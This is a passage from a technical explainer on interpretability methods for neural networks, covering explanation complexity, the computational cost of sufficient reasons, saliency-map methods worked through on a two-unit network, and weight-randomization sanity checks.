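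The researchers recruited 125 people on Mechanical Turk and divided them into four groups. Three groups received explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts. For each of ten photographs, these participants marked every concept as present or absent while the screen updated the scores of four possible scenes. They then guessed the network's answer for that photograph. The fourth group saw ten example photographs for each scene instead of concepts.

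| Explanation | Median time per photograph | Share of present concepts recognized | Correct guesses of the network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example photographs | 11.6 s | – | 60.0% |

In the first three rows, each guess is the scene that scored highest on the concepts the participant had marked. With more concepts, participants took longer in total but spent less time on each concept (1.4 seconds with 32 concepts, compared with 2.2 with 8) and overlooked more of them. Their guesses were hardly better than those of participants who had seen only examples, and accuracy varied so much between participants that the small differences mean little.

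In the second part, participants saw a chart of how often explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts gave the same answer as the network, and chose the trade-off they preferred. 82% chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6% chose 64. The researchers recommend using fewer than 32. Existing methods used far more: 112 for concept bottleneck models, which compute their answer from named concepts; 660 for a method called IBD; and 1,197 for NetDissect, which labels individual units of a network.

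The limit of 32 concepts reflects participants' preference, not a measured drop in performance. The accuracy of their guesses was flat from 8 to 32 concepts, and nobody did the recognition task with 64. Participants had little experience of machine learning, and Ramaswamy and colleagues expect developers who are debugging a model to accept longer explanations. The limit applies most directly to weighted sums in which the reader must check every term. It applies less to methods that draw short explanations from a large vocabulary, such as NetDissect, which chooses from 1,197 names but gives each unit one label.

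### Putting a number on complexity

User studies are slow, so researchers often compute complexity from the attributions alone. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, first turn the attributions aᵢ into shares by ignoring their signs and dividing each by the total, pᵢ = |aᵢ| / Σ|aⱼ|. The complexity is the entropy of the shares:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

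With logarithms to base 2, the entropy is in bits. If the four words of a review have attribution shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.7 × 0.515 + 3 × 0.1 × 3.322 = 1.36 bits. Four equal shares of 0.25 give 2 bits, the maximum for four words. The uneven explanation counts as simpler because most of the attribution is on one word.

Bhatt and colleagues use natural logarithms, which change the numbers but not how explanations rank. They combined the maps of several methods for one handwritten digit, which lowered the complexity from 3.688 for the best single method to 3.208. This is equivalent to going from about 40 equally bright pixels to 25. They point out that an image's explanation has the lowest possible complexity when all the attribution is on a single pixel, which few people would call a good explanation.

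Another measure, also called entropy, is computed from a histogram of the attribution values. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) uses it to score a weight randomization test. Each value goes into a bin, and pᵢ is the proportion of values in bin i. In the uneven example, the value of 0.7 falls into one bin and the three values of 0.1 into another, so the proportions are 1/4 and 3/4 and the entropy is 0.81 bits. Four equal values all fall into the same bin, so their entropy is 0. By this measure, the even explanation is simpler.

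A third common measure, the Gini index, is 0 when all parts have equal attributions and approaches 1 when one of many parts has all the attribution. It agrees with the entropy of the shares in this example.

| Measure | 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | Simpler explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of words with an attribution | 4 | 4 | Neither |
| Entropy of the shares | 1.36 bits | 2 bits | Uneven |
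| Gini index | 0.45 | 0 | Uneven |
| Entropy of the histogram | 0.81 bits | 0 bits | Even |

The order reverses because the entropy of the shares is high when attribution is spread over many parts, while the histogram's entropy is high when the parts have many different values. Reporting "entropy" without a formula is therefore of little use.

Neither version accounts for where the pixels are. Shuffling a heatmap's pixels could turn one bright patch over the beak into scattered dots, giving the reader hundreds of chunks to take in instead of one, but both entropies would stay the same. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) observes that entropy is convenient to compute but may not match how people think of complexity. It also covers work that equates low complexity with visual clarity, and by that standard guided backpropagation does better than the plain gradient. But guided backpropagation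 gave nearly the same maps of bone X-rays with trained and random weights, so a visually simple map can contain almost no information about the model.

*What Makes a Good Explanation?* describes one measure that does involve the model. Effective complexity is the smallest number of top-ranked features needed to keep the model's expected error within a chosen tolerance. It takes more work to compute because it requires running the model, but an explanation can't get a good score just by assigning all the importance to one pixel.

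### What it costs to find the shortest explanation

A gradient map takes little computation, but it describes only the effects of small changes to the input. Stronger claims can take much more computation to establish. Barceló, Monet and colleagues studied two such claims in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020), for classifiers with yes-or-no features and two possible answers.

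A **sufficient reason** is a set of features that guarantees the answer whatever values the other features take. It is like an anchor with 100% precision. The **smallest change** is the fewest features one must flip to get a different answer, so it is the shortest possible counterfactual.

For example, a classifier might compute the score 3·fantastic + funny + moving − 2·dull, where each word counts as 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent, and label a review positive if the score is at least 1. A review that contains "fantastic", "funny" and "moving" but not "dull" scores 5. The word "fantastic" is a sufficient reason for the positive label, because even if the other two good words were deleted and "dull" were added, the score would be 3 − 2 = 1. But deleting only "fantastic" leaves a score of 2, which is still positive. The smallest change that flips the label is to delete "fantastic"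 and add "dull", which gives a score of 0.

In a linear model like this one, both answers are easy to find. The computer ranks the features by how strongly their current values support the answer (here 3 for the presence of "fantastic", 2 for the absence of "dull" and 1 for each of the others) and works down the list. For other models, the problem can be much harder:

| Problem | Decision trees | Linear models | ReLU networks |
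|---|---|---|---|
| Find the smallest change | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Check a proposed sufficient reason | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Find the smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Count the inputs with a given answer when some features are fixed | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Polynomial time" means that the work grows at most like a fixed power of the problem's size, which is usually manageable. For the other entries, complexity theorists expect that no polynomial-time algorithm exists. In an NP-complete problem, a computer can quickly check a proposed solution but may need a very long search to find one. In a coNP-complete problem, only a "no" answer can be checked quickly. One counterexample refutes a proposed sufficient reason, but confirming it may mean ruling out every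 combination of the other features, and just 20 other words give more than a million combinations. The class Σ₂ᵖ is harder still because it involves searching among candidates that are themselves hard to check. #P-complete problems are the counting counterpart of NP-complete ones.

Finding the shortest sufficient reason for a decision tree's answer is NP-complete, which is surprising because people often treat trees as the standard example of a readable model. Anyone can read a sufficient reason off the path from the top of the tree to the answer, but a shorter one may exist.

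Barceló and colleagues see their results as supporting the common belief that trees and linear models are more interpretable than neural networks. They also prove, under a further assumption from complexity theory, that when the weights have few digits, the smallest change is harder to find for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6. They stress that their notion of interpretability isn't definitive, that the results describe the worst case, and that the ranking of models depends on the question. For example, trees do better than linear models on one row of the table and worse on another. Easy computation also doesn't imply easy reading, since a linear model with a million weights is still in the "polynomial time" column.

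Later work has mostly confirmed the difficulty. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) extends the analysis to networks with continuous inputs and to weaker guarantees. If the prediction only has to stay the same when the other features are set to a baseline, finding the smallest sufficient reason is still NP-complete. If it has to stay the same however those features change within a given range, the problem is again Σ₂ᵖ-complete. For the version with a range, no fast algorithm can guarantee even a set within a factor of roughly √n of the smallest, where n is the number of features (√n is 100 for an image of 10,000 pixels).

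In practice, researchers settle for a set from which no single feature can be removed. The procedure in *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) starts with all the features and removes them one at a time, putting a feature back if the rest no longer guarantee the answer. It checks this with a verifier, a program that proves statements about networks. The result may be much larger than the smallest sufficient reason and is still slow to compute. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025), explanations of this general kind took about 45 minutes per image for handwritten digits, and over 7 hours per image for a larger network and small colour photographs. Judging minimality by what a particular verifier can prove was much faster and made the explanations less than 3% larger.

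### Guarantees that hold most of the time

A strict sufficient reason must hold for every possible combination of values of the other features, including unrealistic ones, so it is often too long to be useful. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) analyses a relaxed version, in which the answer must stay the same with probability at least δ when the other features vary at random. This can shorten the explanation but creates a new difficulty.

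Adding a word to an explanation can make it worse. Suppose a classifier calls a review positive if it contains both "not" and "bad" or neither, and each word occurs in 20% of reviews, independently of the other. It therefore calls the review "not bad" positive. If no words are fixed, a random review gets the same answer with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%. Fixing "not" lowers this to 20%, because the answer is then positive only if "bad" also occurs. Fixing both words raises it to 100%. With δ = 60%, a procedure that starts with both words and drops one at a time would stop immediately, because either word alone gives only 20%, even though fixing no words would have been enough.

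For this reason, finding a sufficient set that contains no smaller one is NP-hard in the relaxed version, even for decision trees. This problem doesn't arise if the explanation concerns the classifier in general. The measure is then how often two random reviews that agree on the fixed words get the same answer. In the example, this is 56% with no words fixed, 68% with "not" fixed and 100% with both fixed. Bassan and colleagues prove that this probability never falls when a feature is added. They derive polynomial-time algorithms for such global explanations, including ones for neural networks if a fixed dataset stands in for all possible inputs. But a global explanation doesn't show why the review "not bad" was classified as positive, and most saliency maps are meant to explain individual results like this.

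### Short explanations and complete ones

Some models have no short explanation. Suppose a classifier takes a majority vote among 101 words, all of which are present in a text. The smallest sufficient reason contains 51 words, and changing the answer also requires removing at least 51. A list of ten words would be easy to read, but it would leave out most of what decided the answer, and a better search algorithm wouldn't find a shorter sufficient reason.

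Real explanations can have the same problem in a milder form. In the bedroom example, the eight concepts with the largest weights make up only about half of the total absolute weight of all 37. Showing only those eight stays well within the limit of 32 but leaves out the other half of the weight. How much this matters depends on which concepts are in the photograph.

The evidence on text is similar. *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) compared eight explanation methods on a dataset of 2,000 film reviews. Integrated gradients, which sums the gradient along a path from a baseline, gave the simplest explanations by entropy and the Gini index. DeepLIFT, which compares the network's activations with those for a baseline, scored best overall on faithfulness, and SHAP agreed best with the words that people had marked as important. The comparison covers only one classifier and one dataset,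 and measures of faithfulness are disputed, but it is a reason not to choose a method by its complexity score.

It is less clear how much completeness helps the reader. In the study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, going from 8 to 32 concepts didn't improve people's guesses. However, the study used only photographs for which the explanation, applied correctly, gave the network's answer. This removed a disadvantage of explanations with 8 concepts, which would normally be wrong more often than those with 32. Lage and colleagues mention mixed findings from earlier work. In a recommendation system, complete explanations helped people understand accurately how the system worked. In clinical software, very detailed explanations increased trust but also led doctors to rely on the system too much, while short ones reduced both trust and over-reliance.

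The choice then depends on how much an omission would matter. A developer looking for a shortcut can take ten minutes to read a list of 37 concepts, and may need to because the shortcut may well be the 30th. A doctor with half a minute needs the short version, preferably with a note that it covers only half of the weight.

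## Computing a saliency map

Most saliency maps take far less work to compute than a short sufficient reason, between one and a few hundred backward passes through the network. The methods differ in what they send backwards, so a bright pixel means something different in each. A network with two inputs and two hidden units is enough to show the differences:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

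f = h₁ − 2·h₂

At the input x = (2, 1), the hidden units h₁ and h₂ output 3 and 1, so the score f is 3 − 2 × 1 = 1. Increasing x₁ raises both hidden units, but the score subtracts twice h₂, so it falls. Increasing x₂ raises h₁ and lowers h₂, and both changes raise the score.

### The gradient, with and without the input

The plain gradient assigns each input the slope of the score:

φᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ

For the small network, the gradient is (−1, 3). Raising x₁ by 0.1 lowers the score by 0.1, and raising x₂ by 0.1 increases it by 0.3. Simonyan and colleagues justified the method by pointing out that a deep network behaves approximately like a linear model close to a given photograph, with the gradient as its weights.

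Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the input's value:

φᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

The result is (−2, 3). These numbers are contributions to the score rather than rates of change, because in a linear model wᵢxᵢ is exactly the amount that input i adds. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) accept this argument but warn about two side effects. First, the product looks sharper than the gradient, but some of that sharpness may come from the photograph. An edge between black and white shows up in the product even where the gradient has no edge. Second, a pixel with the value 0 always gets an attribution of 0. If black is stored as 0, a map for a black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball.

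### Integrated Gradients and completeness

A gradient can be zero for an input that matters a great deal. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although the score would be 0 instead of 1 without the input. Their method, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input and multiplies the average by the distance travelled:

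φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. The average is 0.5, and multiplying by 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the whole change in the score.

For the two-unit network with baseline (0, 0), both hidden units are active all along the line from the baseline to the input, so the gradient stays at (−1, 3). Integrated Gradients therefore gives (−2, 3), the same as gradient times input.

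These attributions add up to 1, the difference between the score at the input and the score at the baseline. This property is called completeness:

Σφᵢ = f(x) − f(x′)

Integrated Gradients always satisfies completeness, because summing the slopes along a path gives the total rise between its ends. This property lets people read attributions as shares of the score. For one molecule that a chemistry network classified as active, Sundararajan and colleagues reported that pairs of bonded atoms contributed 46% of the score and all other pairs −3%.

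Gradient times input can be complete for nonlinear models, so Sarpong and Commey's claim that it is complete only for linear models is slightly too strict. The two-unit network isn't linear, but its products still add up to f because it has no added constants, so doubling the input doubles the score. With a constant, completeness can fail. For f(x) = ReLU(x − 1) at x = 2, the score is 1 and Integrated Gradients from 0 gives 1, but gradient times input gives 2.

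Completeness also shows a mistake in "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" (Adebayo et al., 2018). In a linear model f(x) = w·x + b, the gradient is w everywhere, so Integrated Gradients must give (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)·wᵢ. The paper gives half of that because its integral contains an extra factor of α. With w = 3, x = 2 and a baseline of 0, the score rises by 6, but the paper's version accounts for only 3. Its general definition of the method is correct, and scaling a map for display removes a factor of one half that applies to every pixel.

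Software approximates the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually come within 5% of the exact value, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend checking whether the attributions add up to the change in score and using more steps if they don't.

Choosing the baseline takes more thought. Sundararajan and colleagues want one with a score near zero and no signal of its own, and they suggest a black image or, for text, all-zero embeddings. Sarpong and Commey consider the zero baseline almost always wrong for images and prefer a blurred or average image. A black pixel doesn't differ from a black baseline, so it gets no attribution even if the network relies on it. The choice of baseline can even flip the signs of the attributions. If the baseline for the two-unit network is (0, 2), where the score is 2,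 both signs flip and the attributions become (0.67, −1.67). They sum to −1, as completeness requires. Neither result is wrong, because each explains the difference in score from a different baseline.

### SmoothGrad

Raw gradient maps of photographs look speckled. The network may really depend on scattered pixels, but Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the slope fluctuates over tiny distances. They changed a photograph so slightly that a person could see no difference, and followed the gradient for one pixel along the way. The network classified every intermediate image correctly, but the gradient changed a lot. SmoothGrad therefore averages the gradient over n copies of the image with random noise ε added:

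φᵢ = (1/n) · Σₖ ∂f(x + εₖ)/∂xᵢ

The values in the averaged map are also slopes, but they describe a neighbourhood of the image instead of a single point. In the two-unit network, a little noise leaves the average at about (−1, 3). Noise with a standard deviation of 1 makes x₁ smaller than x₂ in about 24% of the copies. This switches h₂ off in those copies and changes the average to about (−0.54, 2.50).

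Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values and found little improvement beyond 50 copies. They chose these settings by looking at the maps. On 200 random photographs, the maps also seemed more coherent (the highlights lay more on the object) than those of the gradient or Integrated Gradients. This is evidence that the maps are plausible, but not that they are faithful to the model.

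*AdaptGrad* (2024) points out that the added noise pushes some pixels outside the valid range, for example below black. The network was not trained on such values, and the gradients there add new noise to the average. In a simple experiment, this accounted for as much as 12.62%.

Some versions, including the formula that Sarpong and Commey give, average the absolute values of the gradients. They note that the signed average is the exact gradient of a smoothed version of the network, while the absolute average isn't the gradient of any smoothed network. If a pixel's gradient is 1 in one copy of the image and −1 in another, the signed average is 0 and the absolute average is 1.

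### Guided backpropagation

Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, wanted sharp pictures of what activates the units in a network's higher layers. Ordinary backpropagation blocks the backward signal at every ReLU that was inactive. An older technique, the deconvolutional network, blocks the signal wherever it is negative. Guided backpropagation does both. If a ReLU has the output h and the signal R reaches it from above, it passes on

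R if h > 0 and R > 0, and otherwise 0.

In the two-unit network, the signal is 1 at h₁ and −2 at h₂. The method drops the negative signal, so only the signal through h₁ reaches the inputs, and the resulting map is (1, 1). Someone reading this map would conclude that x₁ supports the score as much as x₂ does, but x₁ lowers the score. The map also understates x₂, because two thirds of x₂'s true slope comes from lowering h₂.

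The dropped signals belong to units that lower the output, so the maps show only supporting evidence. *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) explains that a pixel stands out only if a path of active units and positive derivatives connects it to the output. Springenberg and colleagues call the result an "imputed version" of the gradient, not a true gradient. It therefore can't easily be interpreted as a rate of change or a share of the score.

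### Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM

Guided backpropagation's maps also don't distinguish well between categories. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) shows that, for a photograph of a cat and a dog, its maps for the two animals look very similar. An earlier method, CAM, separated them but worked only for networks with a particular final stage, so developers often had to change the network and retrain it. Grad-CAM works with a much wider range of convolutional networks without changes or retraining.

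It uses the feature maps Aᵏ of a late convolutional layer, which record how strongly the layer's k-th filter responds at each position. Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last such layer because it responds to meaningful things such as object parts and still keeps track of where they are. The method takes the gradient of the logit with respect to each feature map and averages it over all Z positions. It uses these averages as weights:

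αₖ = (1/Z) · Σᵢⱼ ∂f/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

Suppose a layer has two filters and two positions, left and right. The filter for stripes responds with (6, 0) and the filter for grass with (1, 5). If their weights for "tiger cat" are 0.5 and −0.4, the weighted sum is (2.6, −2) and the final map is (2.6, 0). The last ReLU sets the negative value to zero because Selvaraju and colleagues wanted to see only evidence for the category. Without this step, the maps sometimes covered other objects too.

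A bright cell means that the filters active there raise the score on average across the image, but not necessarily at that cell. If stripes raise the score on the left and lower it equally on the right, their average weight is 0 and they don't appear on the map. A later variant, HiResCAM, leaves out the averaging for this reason.

Grad-CAM maps are also coarse, with 14 by 14 cells for two common networks. Guided Grad-CAM enlarges the map to the size of the photograph and multiplies it, pixel by pixel, by the guided backpropagation map. Grad-CAM provides the region, and guided backpropagation adds detail, such as a tiger cat's stripes. Neither method shows negative evidence, so their product doesn't either.

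### Relevance propagation and DeepLIFT

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) sends shares of the score backwards instead of slopes. The output unit starts with relevance f, and every unit divides its relevance among the units below it according to how much each contributed to its sum. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, set out several versions. In the basic one, unit i receives

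Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ xₖwₖⱼ) · Rⱼ

In the two-unit network, h₁ contributes 3 to the score and h₂ contributes −2, so their relevances are 3 and −2. The rule divides the 3 from h₁ into 2 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. For h₂, x₁ contributed 2 and x₂ contributed −1, which sum to 1, so the rule divides the −2 into −4 for x₁ and 2 for x₂. The totals are (−2, 3), the same as gradient times input. The two methods agree for any ReLU network without bias terms. The rule is unstable when it divides by a sum close to zero, so a common variant adds a small constant to the denominator.

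Another variant keeps only positive contributions:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ ([xᵢwᵢⱼ]⁺ / Σₖ [xₖwₖⱼ]⁺) · Rⱼ

Here [z]⁺ means ReLU(z). The rule is intended to show the evidence for the prediction. In the example, h₁ receives all of the relevance and divides it into 0.67 for x₁ and 0.33 for x₂. These attributions add up to the score, yet the one for x₁ is still positive and twice as large as the one for x₂, so a map can be complete and still be wrong about which inputs help. A family of rules between these two weights positive contributions by α and negative ones by β, with α − β = 1.

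DeepLIFT, which *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) introduced, addresses the same flat regions as Integrated Gradients but needs only one backward pass. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) describes its Rescale rule, which replaces the slope of each ReLU with a ratio of changes from the baseline:

m = (change in the ReLU's output) / (change in the ReLU's input)

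For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), moving x from 0 to 2 changes the ReLU's input from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule divides the change in output by the change in input, which gives 0.5, so x gets an attribution of 2 × 0.5 = 1, where the gradient gave 0. On the two-unit network with a zero baseline, the same rule gives (−2, 3). A second rule, RevealCancel, treats positive and negative changes separately, which helps when they cancel out inside a unit. DeepLIFT is also complete, a property that *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021) calls "summation-to-delta".

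Sundararajan and colleagues object that DeepLIFT and LRP can give different answers for two networks that always produce the same output. Their example compares ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) with ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)). At the input (3, 1) with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives (1.5, −0.5) for the first and (2, −1) for the second. This is a flaw if the explanation is meant to describe the network's behaviour, but less of one if it is meant to describe how a particular network reaches its output.

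### Methods that only query the model

Other methods change the input and watch the output, so they work even without access to the weights. LIME is one of them. Occlusion, which *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) applied to image networks, covers one patch p at a time and records the fall in the score:

φₚ = f(x) − f(x with p covered)

In the two-unit network, setting x₁ to 0 leaves the score at 1, and setting x₂ to 0 lowers it to −2, so the attributions are (0, 3). They don't add up to 1 because occlusion removes each input only while the other is present. Covering patches one by one is also slow. Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM highlighted very similar regions with a small fraction of the computation.

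SHAP is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. It adds the inputs one at a time, records how much each changes the score, and averages these changes over every possible order. Suppose that when x₁ is added first, it lowers the score by 2 and x₂ then raises it by 3. If x₂ is added first, it raises the score by 1 and x₁ then changes nothing. The averages are −1 for x₁ and 2 for x₂, which sum to the total change of 1. Exact values require the score for every subset of inputs, which is generally infeasible beyond about 20 inputs, so programs sample subsets or take shortcuts. DeepSHAP, for example, averages DeepLIFT's results over many baselines.

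The table collects the results for the two-unit network at (2, 1), with zeros as the baseline or replacement value.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ | Meaning of the numbers | Add up to the change in score? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | −1 | 3 | Slope at the input | No |
| Gradient times input | −2 | 3 | Slope times value | Yes, without added constants |
| Integrated Gradients | −2 | 3 | Share of the change from the baseline | Yes |
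| SmoothGrad, little noise | −1 | 3 | Average slope nearby | No |
| Guided backpropagation | 1 | 1 | Signal along supporting paths | No |
| LRP, basic rule | −2 | 3 | Share of the score | Yes, without added constants |
| LRP, positive contributions only | 0.67 | 0.33 | Share of the score among supporting inputs | Yes, in this network |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | −2 | 3 | Share of the change from the baseline | Yes |
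| Occlusion | 0 | 3 | Fall in score when the input is removed | No |
| SHAP | −1 | 2 | Average change when the input is added | Yes |

### From numbers to colours

The same attributions can produce very different pictures. The first decision is whether to keep their signs. Taking absolute values turns (−2, 3) into (2, 3), so x₁ appears to raise the score substantially when it lowers it, and the attributions add up to 5 instead of 1. In a network that computes x₁ + 3·x₂, x₁ does raise the score and the signed attributions at this input are (2, 3), so the two networks have identical absolute-value maps.

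Taking absolute values discards the sign of each attribution, which can matter. Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a network that grades eye disease from photographs of the retina. The insides of lesions got negative attributions and their rims got positive ones, which suggests that the network relied on the boundaries. With absolute values, the insides and rims would both have been bright.

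Smilkov and colleagues preferred the absolute value of the gradient for ordinary photographs because the resulting maps were clearer. They suggest that the gradient's sign in these photographs depends on the surroundings. Brightening a white ball on a dark background may raise the score for "ball", while brightening a dark ball on a white background may lower it, so a negative gradient on the dark ball doesn't mean the ball counts against the category. The sign is easier to interpret for handwritten digits, which are always white on black in the dataset they used.

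The next step is to scale the map, often by dividing it by its largest absolute value, which turns (−2, 3) into (−0.67, 1). The scaled map no longer shows how large the attributions were, so a network whose score was twice as high for every input would get the same map. Stretching a signed map so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1 is riskier, because an attribution of zero becomes 0.4 in this example and looks like moderate support. A few extreme pixels can also leave the rest of a map almost black. Smilkov and colleagues therefore cap the values at the 99th percentile, which gives about 500 pixels in a 224 by 224 photograph the same maximum brightness.

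Colours have no fixed meaning in saliency maps, so a map without a legend is easy to misread. Sundararajan and colleagues mark words with positive attributions in red and negative ones in blue, but in their retina images green is positive and red is negative. One figure by Selvaraju and colleagues uses red for evidence in the Grad-CAM maps and blue for evidence in the occlusion maps next to them.

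A colour photograph has three attributions per pixel, and a program has to combine them into one. If they are 0.5, −0.4 and 0.1, the signed sum is 0.2, the sum of absolute values is 1.0, and the largest absolute value, which Simonyan and colleagues used, is 0.5. Only the signed sum preserves completeness. For text, the program has to combine the attributions for the hundreds of numbers in a token's embedding in one of these ways, and then do the same across tokens when a word consists of several. Display choices can change a method's score in the sanity checks even though the network and the attributions stay the same.

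### What to report with a map

Sarpong and Commey sort the methods into four families. Shapley methods include SHAP, and path methods include Integrated Gradients. Perturbation methods include occlusion and LIME. Gradient and backpropagation methods include most of the others, such as Grad-CAM, LRP and DeepLIFT. Five choices underlie these families: what counts as an absent input, which baseline to use, which path to follow from the baseline to the input, how to alter the input, and what the backward pass must conserve.

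They argue that we can learn about the model from a disagreement between two maps only if the methods share these choices. For the same network and baseline, Integrated Gradients gives (−2, 3) and SHAP gives (−1, 2), because Integrated Gradients moves all the inputs together and SHAP adds them one at a time. Such differences are common. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

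They propose a checklist of ten items to report and fill it in for Integrated Gradients on an image classifier:

| Item | Their example |
|---|---|
| Model and output | ResNet-50, logit of the predicted category |
| Features and display | Single pixels |
| Baseline | The photograph, heavily blurred |
| Meaning of an absent feature | The baseline's value |
| Path or sampling | Straight line, 200 steps |
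| Mathematical properties | Completeness and five others |
| Approximation error | Below 1%, compared with 2,000 steps |
| Sanity checks | Passed when layers were randomized one after another |
| Faithfulness or stability | One score for each |
| Known weaknesses | Flat regions, unnatural images along the path |

The second item covers whether the map is signed, scaled, clipped or smoothed, but the example specifies only that the features are pixels. A reader could use this report to recompute the attributions but not to reproduce the displayed map.

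## Testing a method by randomizing the weights or the labels

The checklist's entry about randomized layers refers to a test that Adebayo and colleagues introduced in 2018. The idea comes from statistics, where researchers compare a real result with results from deliberately scrambled data. For this test, they scramble the network's weights and check whether the saliency map changes. In a second test, they scramble the training labels instead.

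### The weight randomization test

The main version of the test is called cascading randomization:

1. Compute the saliency map of an input for one category, using the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random numbers and leave all other layers as they are.
3. Compute the map again for the same input and the same category.
4. Randomize the next layer down, keep the layers above it random, and compute another map. Continue until every layer is random.
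5. Score how similar each new map is to the original, and average the scores over many inputs.

In the layer-by-layer version, one layer is randomized at a time while the others keep their trained weights. This shows which layers a map depends on, whereas the cascade shows how the map changes as more layers lose their trained weights. The researchers also ran a cascade from the bottom layer upwards.

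The new weights came from a truncated normal distribution, a bell curve without its extreme values. For the small networks, this distribution had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.01. A uniform distribution, in which all values within a range are equally likely, led to the same results. In the large network, the randomization also covered the added constants and the variables of batch normalization, a step that rescales the numbers between layers.

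It is worth checking that the randomization has broken the model. *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper by the same group, measured the network's accuracy on 1,000 test images after each stage of randomization. The trained network's accuracy was 97%.

### The test on the two-unit network

The network with two hidden units from the previous section shows how the test can distinguish between methods. At the input (2, 1), its hidden units output 3 and 1, and its top weights are 1 and −2. If a random draw replaces these weights with 2 and −0.3, the score rises from 1 to 2 × 3 − 0.3 × 1 = 5.7. Increasing x₁ now raises the score, whereas before it lowered it.

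| Method | Trained weights | Random top weights | Scaled, trained | Scaled, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (−1, 3) | (1.7, 2.3) | (−0.33, 1) | (0.74, 1) |
| Gradient times input | (−2, 3) | (3.4, 2.3) | (−0.67, 1) | (1, 0.68) |
| Guided backpropagation | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

The gradient changes with the network. Guided backpropagation discards the negative signal at the second hidden unit in both networks, so its map comes entirely from the first unit. The signal at the first unit doubles, but dividing the map by its largest value removes the doubling, so the maps for the two networks look the same.

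Another draw could have given a different result. With top weights of 2 and 0.3, guided backpropagation has no negative signal to discard and gives (2.3, 1.7), the same as the gradient. A single draw on a tiny network is therefore weak evidence about a method. The experiments used networks with thousands of units and averaged over many images.

### Scoring the similarity of two maps

Adebayo and colleagues scaled every map to lie between −1 and 1 and compared maps with four scores. Two of these are versions of the Spearman rank correlation, which measures whether two maps put the pixels in the same order. If no two pixels tie, it is

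ρ = 1 − 6·Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of pixels and dᵢ is the difference between pixel i's ranks in the two maps. The score is 1 for the same order, −1 for the reverse order and about 0 for unrelated orders. The earlier paper chose it because the main use of an explanation is to rank the parts of the input.

The Spearman rank correlation ρ between two maps can depend heavily on whether one takes absolute values first. Suppose a trained network gives four pixels the attributions 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and a randomized network gives them 0.8, −0.6, −0.4 and 0.2. Ranked by signed value, the pixels are 1, 2, 3, 4 in the first map and 1, 4, 3, 2 in the second. The squared differences add up to 8, so ρ = 1 − 48/60 = 0.2. Taking absolute values first makes the two maps identical, so ρ = 1.

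Rank correlation can also miss a change. In the two-unit network, the gradient gives x₂ the higher value before and after randomization, so ρ is 1 even though the value for x₁ has changed sign.

The third score is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures within a small window:

SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + c)(2σ₁₂ + d) / ((μ₁² + μ₂² + c)(σ₁² + σ₂² + d))

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the two maps' mean values in the window, σ₁² and σ₂² are their variances, and σ₁₂ is their covariance. The small constants c and d prevent division by zero. The window slides across both maps, and the score is averaged over all positions. Adebayo and colleagues used windows five pixels wide.

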